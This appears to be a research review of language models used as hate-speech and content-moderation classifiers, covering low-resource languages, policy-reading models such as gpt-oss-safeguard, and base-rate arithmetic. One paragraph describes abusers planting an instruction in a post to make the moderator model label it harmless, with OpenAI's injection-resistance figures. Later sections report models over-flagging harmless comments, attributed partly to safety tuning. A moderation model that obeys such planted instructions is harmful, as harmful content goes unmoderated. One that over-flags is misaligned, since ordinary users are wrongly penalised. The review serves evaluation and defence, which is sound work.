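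The choice of prompt matters just as much. With the simplest question in Portuguese, Qwen would have scored 0.43, and XLM-T would have overtaken it with 50 labels rather than 2,000. I'd first aim for a couple of hundred labelled examples, a fair number of them hateful, since a team needs about that many anyway to test whether its prompt works.

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in 14 languages, using between about 2,000 and 9,000 labelled posts for each language. The fine-tuned models beat every zero-shot model, including GPT-4o, in every language. Beating a stronger prompted model would presumably take more labels, but there seems to be no learning curve yet that includes a leading model of late 2026.

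### When pretraining text is scarce too

The eight languages in the 2025 study all have plenty of text on the web, but many languages without labelled examples don't. This is a serious problem for prompting because a zero-shot model has to get everything from its earlier training, including the vocabulary, the insults and which groups people attack. If it was trained on little text in a language, a prompt can't supply all of that. *Multilingual Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links weaker results in low-resource languages to this lack of pretraining text. Filtering can make the shortage worse. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), filters that remove harmful text risk removing too much text in minority language varieties.

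*AfriHate* shows the effect in 15 African languages, using tweets that native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. The trained model in the table is AfroXLMR-76L, a multilingual model whose pretraining covered all 15 languages, fine-tuned on all the datasets together. The scores are macro-F1.

| Language | Training tweets | Fine-tuned | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, 20-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
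| Algerian Arabic | 716 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Yorùbá | 3,336 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Swahili | 14,760 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Xhosa | 2,502 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Zulu | 2,940 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Tigrinya | 3,547 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 15 | | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's clearest win was in Algerian Arabic, which has by far the fewest labels but is related to a language with a great deal of text. It was far behind in Tigrinya, Zulu and Xhosa. Open models were much worse. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B averaged 0.37 zero-shot, not much better than guessing among three classes, and reached 0.57 and 0.59 with 20-shot prompts. Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, in *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, find a similar weakness in Afaan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya, and report that larger models don't reliably fix it.

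Fine-tuning can make up for some missing pretraining. An earlier version of the African model, AfroXLMR, had no Tigrinya or Twi in its pretraining data. After fine-tuning on one language at a time, it scored 0.75 in Tigrinya and 0.77 in Twi, about the same as the 76-language version fine-tuned the same way. This has limits, as AfriBERTa, whose pretraining didn't include the Arabic script, scored only 0.30 in Algerian Arabic.

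The number of labelled examples alone doesn't determine which method performs better. The Yorùbá data has only 150 hateful tweets, and a classifier trained on Yorùbá had an F1 of 0.07 on that class. GPT-4o with a 20-shot prompt had 0.53, one of the strongest results for prompting on a rare class. The Zulu data has a similar number of hateful tweets, 147, but the classifier trained on Zulu alone had an F1 of 0.69 and GPT-4o had 0.68. Training the classifier on all 15 languages raised its F1 to 0.80 for Zulu but only to 0.12 for Yorùbá.

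Some languages have no test data for certain harms. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A team that prompted a model to find such posts in Hausa would therefore first have to write or collect its own examples to check the results.

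### English or the language itself?

Ghorbanpour's team wrote all their instructions in English and left the posts in their original language. *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025) did the same, because English prompts had worked better on earlier Persian tasks. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 still did so poorly that the study dropped them from its comparison. Neither study tested the same instruction in both English and the language of the posts, so the evidence for English instructions is indirect.

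Another option is to translate the post into English before classifying it. Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite a 2024 study of three South Asian languages in which this worked better than prompting with the original text. In their own experiment, a prompt to translate and then classify was the best zero-shot prompt only in Spanish, and its lead over the next best was negligible. But they limited replies to ten tokens, too few to write out a translation of most posts, so the experiment barely tested this approach.

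In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label about 4,500 Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translate them into English and label the translations. Between 16% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 32% (Qwen2.5 7B) of the labels changed. The models flagged between 2.4% and 9.9% of the posts in English but not in Urdu.

This shows that the labels are unstable, but not that the English ones are better, because Kara-Isitt and colleagues don't report which version agreed more with the human labels. Some labels might also have changed if the models had only reworded the posts in Urdu. Translation quality matters too. On a sample of 125 posts, an open translation system changed 19 to 25% of the labels, and Google Translate changed 12 to 15%. More worryingly, all five models labelled 1,216 posts "normal" in the original, although annotators had labelled them hateful.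 Nobody has checked how many of those are annotation mistakes.

The labels changed least for Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters) and for posts that mix it with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that such posts share more words and tokens with English. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports zero-shot F1 scores of only 0.21 to 0.56 for five small open models on Roman Urdu, which has no standard spelling. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the score of Mistral 7B, the best of these models, from 0.56 to 0.67.

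### Borrowing labels from a related language

A team with no labelled examples in its own language may be able to use labels from another language. In 2022, Röttger's team warned that classifiers trained only on another language did worse than naive baselines. Bokaei and colleagues got much better results with Llama 3 8B, provided that the languages were close. They fine-tuned it on one language at a time and tested each version on all 14. The version trained on Urdu scored 0.85 on Hindi and 0.79 on Bengali, as high as the versions trained on those languages. The English version scored 0.69 on German, compared with 0.90 for the German version, and the Chinese version scored only 0.38 on Arabic.

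Adding more languages didn't always help. Training on all 14 lowered the Persian score from 0.80 to 0.64, while training on a group of related or otherwise compatible languages raised it to 0.83. The researchers chose these groups using the same test results, so the gains may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, found that English is a good starting point when labels are few, unless the English posts come from a different kind of source.

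For Hindi, training a model on labelled examples from another language probably works better than zero-shot prompting. Llama trained on Hindi did better than zero-shot GPT-4o, and Llama trained on Urdu, with no Hindi labels, did as well as the Hindi-trained version.

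## Models that read a written policy: gpt-oss-safeguard

A prompt that only instructs a model to look for "hateful" posts leaves out how a particular platform defines the term. One remedy is to put the platform's full rules in the prompt, which developers call policy as prompt. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released two models built for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They are fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download, modify and run them.

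The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. For example, OpenAI says a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find fake reviews. If a verdict is wrong, the user can read the reasoning, look for the sentence in the policy that caused the error and rewrite it. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain made-up material that doesn't reflect the policy.

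### In what sense this is zero-shot

OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, the model labelled texts under written policies and received a reward when its labels matched those of human experts. The method is therefore zero-shot for a policy that was absent from training, but not for moderation in general, since the model learned from labelled moderation examples. GPT-2 was a stricter test of zero-shot detection because it had no such training.

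Some policies will be newer to the model than others. Rules about cheating in a video game are probably unlike anything in its training, but a platform's hate speech rules may closely resemble OpenAI's. With the hate speech rules, the model may label posts well partly because it learned OpenAI's rules in training, and it could then mislabel posts where the platform's rules differ.

OpenAI recommends the approach when a harm is new or changing, when a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when a developer has too few samples to train a good classifier, or when well-explained labels matter more than speed. Two of these, new harms and scarce samples, are long-tail problems. OpenAI says the approach has done especially well in such situations, but it published no separate results for them.

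### OpenAI's results

OpenAI published results for three general tests. In the first, the model received several internal policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The second used the moderation dataset that Markov and colleagues released in 2022, and the third used ToxicChat, a public collection of user messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Several policies: all labels correct (%) | 2022 moderation set: F1 (%) | ToxicChat: F1 (%) |
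|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first measure is strict because it counts a text as correct only if every label is correct. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that the model was right on about 93% of individual decisions (0.926 to the tenth power is about 0.463). The untrained 120b model's 32.5% would correspond to about 89%. The gap of 14 points may therefore amount to only three or four points per decision. The measure also treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad.

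On the two public datasets, the extra training raised F1 by a modest 2.5 to 4.2 points over an ordinary gpt-oss model given the policy. The 2022 dataset is also a favorable test, because OpenAI built it and used its own internal policies in the prompt. On ToxicChat, which used a short prompt adapted from those policies, GPT-5 thinking did slightly better than both gpt-oss-safeguard models.

None of these tests included a classifier trained on labels for the same policy. OpenAI says such a classifier can still do better if it has tens of thousands of good labels, though it doesn't say by how much. It adds that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks.

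gpt-oss-safeguard may also be vulnerable to people who post abuse and have a reason to mislead the moderator, for instance by adding an instruction to label the post harmless. OpenAI tested a similar trick in a chat setting, where a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted in 73% of cases and the 20b model in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models without the extra training. OpenAI didn't run this test on moderation, so the risk there is uncertain.

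### Longer policies and interacting rules

Real policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's and 26,300 in Meta's. Many rules contain exceptions, so a model can't just look for a rule that sounds relevant.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second has about 29, some of which waive or tighten others. The third has a similar structure but defines its rules with invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about harmful content. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, about six on average. The table gives the percentage of cases in which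 it did.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

When gpt-oss-safeguard read a whole policy whose rules interacted, it almost never got the full list right. It did far better when it judged one rule per prompt. Since it could apply most rules individually, its main difficulty was evidently keeping track of many at once. But the one-rule method requires someone to arrange the policy so that each prompt includes the relevant exceptions, and a policy of 30 rules takes about 30 model calls.

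These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, in which gpt-oss-safeguard beat GPT-5 thinking at handling several policies. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI's internal policies may also have resembled those used in training, while the *SafePyramid* policies were new to every model. Language models wrote the *SafePyramid* conversations and policies, and other language models set the labels by majority vote. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked, so some apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, but wrong labels can't explain a score of 2%.

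Zhang and colleagues also found that a common mistake with independent rules was matching a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a claim to the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. On social media, a model making the same mistake would flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

A model could also score well by ignoring the policy and relying on its own idea of harm. *LPG* (2026) checks for this by deleting only the rule that a text breaks. The text is then allowed, so a model that follows the policy should change its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply user-written policies, did so in only 36%. The check didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, but it shows that training a model on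 policies doesn't guarantee it will follow a new one.

Shieldstral, another specialised model trained to accept different policies, did badly on social media posts. Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's full policy and a random sample of 1,000 posts. It flagged 34% of them, while the general Mistral model it derives from flagged 10% and human annotators flagged 2.7%. The study didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, which can't read the images that many of the posts include.

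### How much the wording matters

Small changes to the prompt greatly changed GPT-2's labels. In a study of hate speech definitions, Melis and colleagues tested whether three newer models, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL, are less sensitive to such changes. They built the definitions from interchangeable parts, so any two differed only in which parts they included. The shortest full definition describes malevolent content that attacks a group or individual because of characteristics shared by the group's members. Optional sentences list those characteristics, describe possible consequences, say that hate can be implicit, or exempt attacks on someone's personality or opinions.

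The researchers tested the definitions on three English datasets, using 3,901 texts from each, 68% of them hateful. They first looked for the best basic definition for each model and dataset, then added the optional sentences to it. The table gives macro-F1 (0 to 100) for HateCheck.

| Definition in the prompt | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| HateCheck's own definition | 76.7 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
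| Shortest full definition | 80.0 | 78.2 | 74.9 |
| Longer, with characteristics, consequences and exceptions | 76.7 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Longer, with characteristics, consequences and implicit hate | 76.0 | 81.7 | 75.4 |

The last two rows differ by one sentence. For Mistral, replacing the sentence about exceptions with the one about implicit hate raised the score by 7.8 points on HateCheck and 9.2 on a dataset of deliberately difficult texts. For Flan-T5, it made no difference on HateCheck. Mistral tends to miss hate, so the sentence about implicit hate probably helps by making it flag more posts. The same sentence could lower the score of a model that already flags too much.

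Llama-3 did best on HateCheck when given no definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that it had seen HateCheck in training, in which case the score is weak evidence about definitions. More generally, the definition used by a dataset's creators worked best in only one of the nine combinations of model and dataset in the first round, and in the second round a longer definition beat it there too. This casts some doubt on the idea that a platform can give a model its rules and get the labels its own staff would give.

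Even the phrasing affected scores. The third dataset consists of real social media comments, and its creators' definition contains the same elements as the shortest full definition, in different words. On that dataset, Llama-3 scored 74.2 with one and 70.7 with the other.

Some additions did work as intended. When Mistral's prompt included a definition with exceptions, its error rate on harmless HateCheck texts that look like hate fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. But a definition with the sentence about implicit hate also lowered the rate, to 28.4%, so roughly half of the improvement may have come from having a definition at all.

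The three models are small by current standards, and their developers didn't train them specifically to read policies. Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky study suggests that newer models make better use of detail. It compared prompts with only short label descriptions to prompts that added principles, detailed rules or both. The detailed rules, which include exceptions, roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Without these rules, the models flagged far too many posts, so specifying what not to flag brought their labels closer to those of the human annotators.

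A platform that edits its policy still has to test the new version on labelled posts, because the same wording can affect different models differently. Developers can also start from an existing policy. OpenAI released a set of policies for protecting teenagers, already formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

### Speed, cost and combined systems

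OpenAI also acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing power to run on everything a platform publishes. It writes out its reasoning before each verdict, while a small classifier produces a score in one pass. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

Majumdar and colleagues spent $26 to $49 labelling their 4,000 posts with Gemini 3.5, depending on the length of the policy, or roughly one cent per post. At that rate, Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day would cost $5 million a day. Text without images would cost less, and a platform can run an open model on its own hardware. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, labelled about 49 posts with images per minute with the full policy and 61 with only the label descriptions, so the longer policy added little time.

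Platforms usually combine large and small models. In one arrangement, a small classifier reads every text and passes only the suspicious ones to a large model. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm. It sets a fast classifier to catch as much as possible, even if that causes many false alarms, and Safety Reasoner then reviews what the classifier selects. In some cases OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and the company can still intervene afterwards.

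Filtering posts with a small classifier first saves a great deal of computing, but it works poorly for new kinds of harm because the large model never receives the posts that the classifier misses. If the classifier flags 60% of posts with a new slur and the large model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 54%. A platform could reduce the problem by also sending the large model a random sample of the posts that the classifier did not flag.

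Another approach is to have the large model label posts in advance and train a small classifier on those labels. Kath and colleagues describe a study of media bias in which three language models labelled 48,330 examples by majority vote. Classifiers trained on these labels did about as well as classifiers trained on human labels, and beat the models that produced the labels by 5 to 9% on a standard measure of correlation. This may be because training on many examples averages out some labelling mistakes.

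A small classifier trained on a large model's labels would learn any mistakes that consistently go in one direction. Kath and colleagues cite research in which models tuned on human preferences, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many texts abusive, while other instruction-tuned models labelled too few. The classifier also has to be retrained when the policy changes, although the large model can relabel the data much faster than people could. For a very rare harm, someone still has to find enough posts for the large model to label.

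A third option is to make the policy-reading model smaller. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a model with 9 billion parameters that answers in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. They trained it on conflicting examples because one policy may forbid what another allows, and a model that memorises a single policy will get the other wrong. They report that it matches or beats much larger models in seven areas of harm, including hate speech and harassment. However, they say that filtering posts before publication requires an answer within 100 milliseconds, so the model may be too slow for that use.

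*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters. The model is an encoder, like BERT, that reads the label definitions together with the text and scores all the labels in one pass. *GLiGuard* reports accuracy close to that of much larger moderation models. However, a set of label definitions is far shorter than a platform's policy and leaves less room for exceptions.

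The developers of *CoPE* and *GLiGuard* tested their own models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compares 33 systems and supports the general claim about speed. On harmful requests to chatbots and the answers to them, the best specialised systems detected as much as the best general models (93 to 96%), and the typical specialised system was about five times as fast. But the comparison left out borderline texts, where a platform's policy makes the most difference.

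### Decided cases instead of rules

A platform can also show the model examples of its past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on Bluesky, using one prompt with the policy and another with ten typical examples of each kind of violation and some harmless posts. Gemini 3.5, the best model, had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Fewer than 30 of those posts were harmful, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Using the examples made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive and slowed Gemma 4 to about 10 posts per minute.

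Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, avoid the long prompt by comparing each new post with a library of decided cases. They work at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote. First, a model called NoteCap turns the post into a structured summary that keeps the wording most likely to matter. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, and the program finds the 16 cases with the most similar lists. Each of these cases votes for its own label only if the post meets that case's similarity threshold. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a human moderator if it meets none of the thresholds.

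To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected cases. The models stay the same, which is why Lu and colleagues call the method training-free.

They tested it on 50,000 public RedNote posts about antagonism between men and women, including text, images and video. Much of the hostility is implicit, expressed through sarcasm or generalisations. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A policy revision with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

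| Method | Original policy: precision / recall (%) | Revised policy: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, zero-shot with the policy | 50 / 50 | 46 / 46 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, fine-tuned | 77 / 77 | 65 / 66 |
| CaseLaw | 85 / 84 | 83 / 83 |

CaseLaw hardly lost any accuracy when the policy changed, but it had an advantage not shown in the table, because the researchers updated the labelled posts in its library to match the new policy. The training data contains 40,000 of these posts, so if the changes were spread evenly, the update required about 8,000 new human decisions. Lu and colleagues don't mention retraining the fine-tuned model on those decisions, and its drop of about 12 points is roughly what one would expect without retraining. The comparison under the original policy is fairer, and there CaseLaw led the fine-tuned model by 7 or 8 points.

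The zero-shot result is a reason for caution about using a written policy as a prompt. Given the policy, a capable 2026 model got only about half of its labels right on mostly implicit hostility. The model had to choose among four levels with fine boundaries, which is harder than answering yes or no, and a prompt written for a different model might have produced better results.

CaseLaw isn't a zero-shot method, and it uses a lot of data. Besides the labelled cases, it needed 100,000 annotated posts to train NoteCap and further labelled posts to set each case's threshold. A moderator could in principle add the first few examples of a new slur to the library and immediately catch similar posts. Lu and colleagues didn't test such a small set of cases, and they report that larger libraries cover rare patterns better.

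## Real posts on Bluesky, and the arithmetic of rare harms

A platform needs to know what share of a detector's flags will be right on ordinary traffic, where almost every post is harmless. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, come closer to answering this than most studies because they tested prompted models on real posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderators' decisions. But harmful posts were far more common in their test than on the site, so estimating the share of flags that would be right on Bluesky takes some arithmetic.

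### Choosing and labelling the posts

Chou and colleagues collected about 1.6 billion posts in August 2025 and took a random 4% of the accounts. They kept only these accounts' English text posts that weren't replies and had no links or mentions, which left 4,339,221. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled 202 of these posts "intolerant", 33 "threat" and 26 "rude". These were too few for a test, so the researchers searched the full collection for at least 520 posts with each label and added random posts without labels.

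Bluesky labelled more than 80% of the harmful posts at least a day after they appeared, so Chou and colleagues think people probably made the decisions. Two of the researchers also judged 520 "rude" posts and 786 unlabelled ones, using Bluesky's definition. Pairs of human judges agreed on 83 to 92% of posts. The models agreed with Bluesky's rudeness labels on 84 to 91%, so they did about as well as people.

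Three of the seven models were open-weight and fit on a single consumer graphics card (gpt-oss-20b, Nemotron Nano 9B and a Qwen3 model). The others were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each prompt contained a post, Bluesky's short definition of the category, and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no".

### Results by category

Chou and colleagues calculated sensitivity and specificity only on posts where the human judges were unanimous. This leaves out borderline posts, so both figures are probably higher than they would be on all posts.

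The models caught 95 to 98% of the rude posts (sensitivity) and left 91 to 96% of the others alone (specificity). Intolerance and threats showed the opposite pattern, with specificity of 98 to 100% but substantially lower sensitivity for every model except GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b. The paper's abstract mistakenly reverses the two patterns. The lowest sensitivity in any category was 72% among the proprietary models and 81% among the open-weight ones. Both figures must be for intolerance or threats, since no model fell below 95% on rudeness. At least one proprietary model therefore missed more than a quarter of the posts in one of these two more serious categories.

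Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the categories' definitions and review criteria, without giving details. The definitions differ in breadth. Rudeness includes "crude language and disrespectful comments", so a model that applies the definition literally will miss few rude posts but flag some friendly swearing. Bluesky defines intolerance only as "Discrimination against protected groups", and a model might not count a stereotype or a hostile joke as discrimination. If this is the reason, a fuller definition could help, as a sentence about implicit hate helped Mistral in Melis and colleagues' tests. Chou and colleagues report only one wording for each category.

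The proprietary models' scores also partly reflect a separate filter. Microsoft's Azure service, which supplied GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4, blocked some of the posts, and Chou and colleagues counted each block as a "yes". In the threat test, Azure blocked 255 posts for GPT-5 and 324 for GPT-4o. If most of these were threats, the filter labelled about half of the threats or more. This may partly explain GPT-5's high sensitivity, though gpt-oss-20b did well with no recorded blocks.

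### One threat in a thousand posts

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts are threats and a detector has a sensitivity of 95%. It catches 95 of them, and its specificity determines how many of the 99,900 harmless posts it also flags. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The last column of the table gives the precision of the same detector on a balanced test set, where half of the posts are threats.

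| Specificity | Threats flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision, 1 threat per 1,000 posts | Precision, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| 99.9% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% | 99.9% |

Sensitivity has much less effect. At 99% specificity, a detector that caught every threat would still have a precision of only 9.1%.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. With the detector, moderators would find 95 threats by reading 1,094 flagged posts instead of about 95,000 random ones. But a platform that automatically hid every flagged post would hide more than ten harmless posts for each threat. A second model can check the flags, as in the two-stage systems described earlier, but this helps only if it doesn't repeat the first model's mistakes.

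Threats are even rarer on Bluesky than in this example, going by its labels, which mark 33 of 4.3 million posts as threats, or about one in 130,000. At 99% specificity, a detector would flag about 43,000 posts that aren't threats. However, the labels must understate the amount of harm, since it is hard to believe that only 26 of the posts were rude. Some of the apparent false alarms would therefore be correct.

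A test with a few hundred harmless posts can't show that a detector is specific enough for rare harms. If a model flags none of 786 harmless posts, its measured specificity is 100%, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, with one threat per thousand posts and 95% sensitivity, precision would be only about 20%. To be reasonably confident that specificity is above 99.9%, a team would need to test about 3,000 random harmless posts and get no false alarms.

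### What balanced test sets hide

On the balanced test, the three detectors in the table look almost equally good. Researchers often use such tests. For example, *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 YouTube videos, half of them harmful. Balancing gives false alarms and misses equal weight and stops a model from scoring well by giving every text the same label. But a detector's precision on a balanced test does not necessarily hold on a platform.

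Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, show the effect with real comments. Their prompts included four examples, so this isn't strictly a zero-shot result. On a Jigsaw dataset in which 11% of comments are toxic, Llama-3 8B had a precision of 28%. When the researchers removed harmless comments until half were toxic, precision rose to 76%. The rise came only from the changed mix of comments, since in both cases the model caught 98% of the toxic comments and, the figures imply, wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. If one comment in a thousand were toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.3%.

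False alarms also inflate estimates of how common a harm is. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1.1% of the posts in the earlier example, 11 times the true share of threats. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model for such estimates. Because false alarms cause most of the error for rare harms, its developers optimise the prompt to reduce them while keeping recall acceptable. Before they use a new measure, they compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people.

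### Trained classifiers on a random day of tweets

The formula for precision doesn't depend on how a detector works, so trained classifiers have the same problem. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The researchers tested trained classifiers, including Perspective, and two prompted models with 8 billion parameters.

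Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests. Part of the gap is due to differences in the base rate. A detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful cases, which is about 0.7% for the tweets and about 70% for the functional tests.

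| Detector | English tweets: average precision (%) | French tweets: average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 10.1 | 37.7 |
| Best open-source trained classifier | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Aya 23 8B, zero-shot | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The trained classifiers usually beat the prompted models, but no detector had both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country. To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English. Reading the top 1% would catch only 20 to 40% in most cases. These estimates are uncertain because some samples contain very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya).

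The two prompted models are small and date from 2024. But most of the tweets that GPT-5.1 flagged in Tonneau's 2026 study also weren't hateful, so newer models still have this problem.

### Thresholds

A trained classifier outputs scores, so a platform can choose a threshold that suits its base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 95 of 100 threats with 999 false alarms at one threshold, and 60 threats with 60 false alarms at a higher one. Raising the threshold increases precision from 9% to 50% but misses 35 more threats.

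A model that answers only "yes" or "no" gives the platform just one combination of sensitivity and specificity. Changing the prompt may produce another, but the effect is hard to predict. Ghorbanpour and Fraser told their models to answer "no" if unsure, yet Llama-3 flagged 37% of the Jigsaw comments, more than three times the share that was toxic.

If a service doesn't show the probabilities of "yes" and "no", a user can still get a score by asking the model for a rating, for example from 0 to 100. Either kind of score is useful only if it tends to be higher for harmful posts than for harmless ones.

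### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Language models differ greatly in whether they tend to miss harmful content or flag harmless content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 200 items, half harmful and half harmless, from each of seven safety benchmarks. The items include statements about minorities and requests to chatbots. The table gives the results for seven general models.

| Model | Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) |
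|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 26.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7 | 24.9 |

Training may explain some of this. *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding that models tuned on human preferences over-flag abuse while other instruction-tuned models under-flag it. According to Kath and colleagues, the paper links the under-flagging, by Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, to training data in which most examples had a negative label. It attributes the over-flagging, by Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, to safety tuning that encourages caution. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

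This doesn't give a reliable rule for newer models. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini have presumably had a lot of safety tuning, but in Hu's test they missed harmful items more often than they flagged harmless ones. On Bluesky, most of the models were more likely to miss intolerance and threats than to raise false alarms, but for rudeness, false alarms were more common. A platform therefore has to measure both errors for each model and category.

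Recent models can also over-flag ordinary comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared language models with crowdworkers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The crowdworkers labelled 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57%. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27%.

Many of the false alarms came from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Insults often address someone directly, so "you" may act as a shortcut for detecting toxicity, much as mentions of minorities do. *Don't Go To Extremes*, a 2024 study of implicit hate,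 found that language models were too sensitive to mentions of particular groups.

### Is a model's confidence usable?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Hu measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for six open models, using the probability each model assigned to its chosen label as its confidence. All six were overconfident, with gaps of 13 to 37 percentage points.

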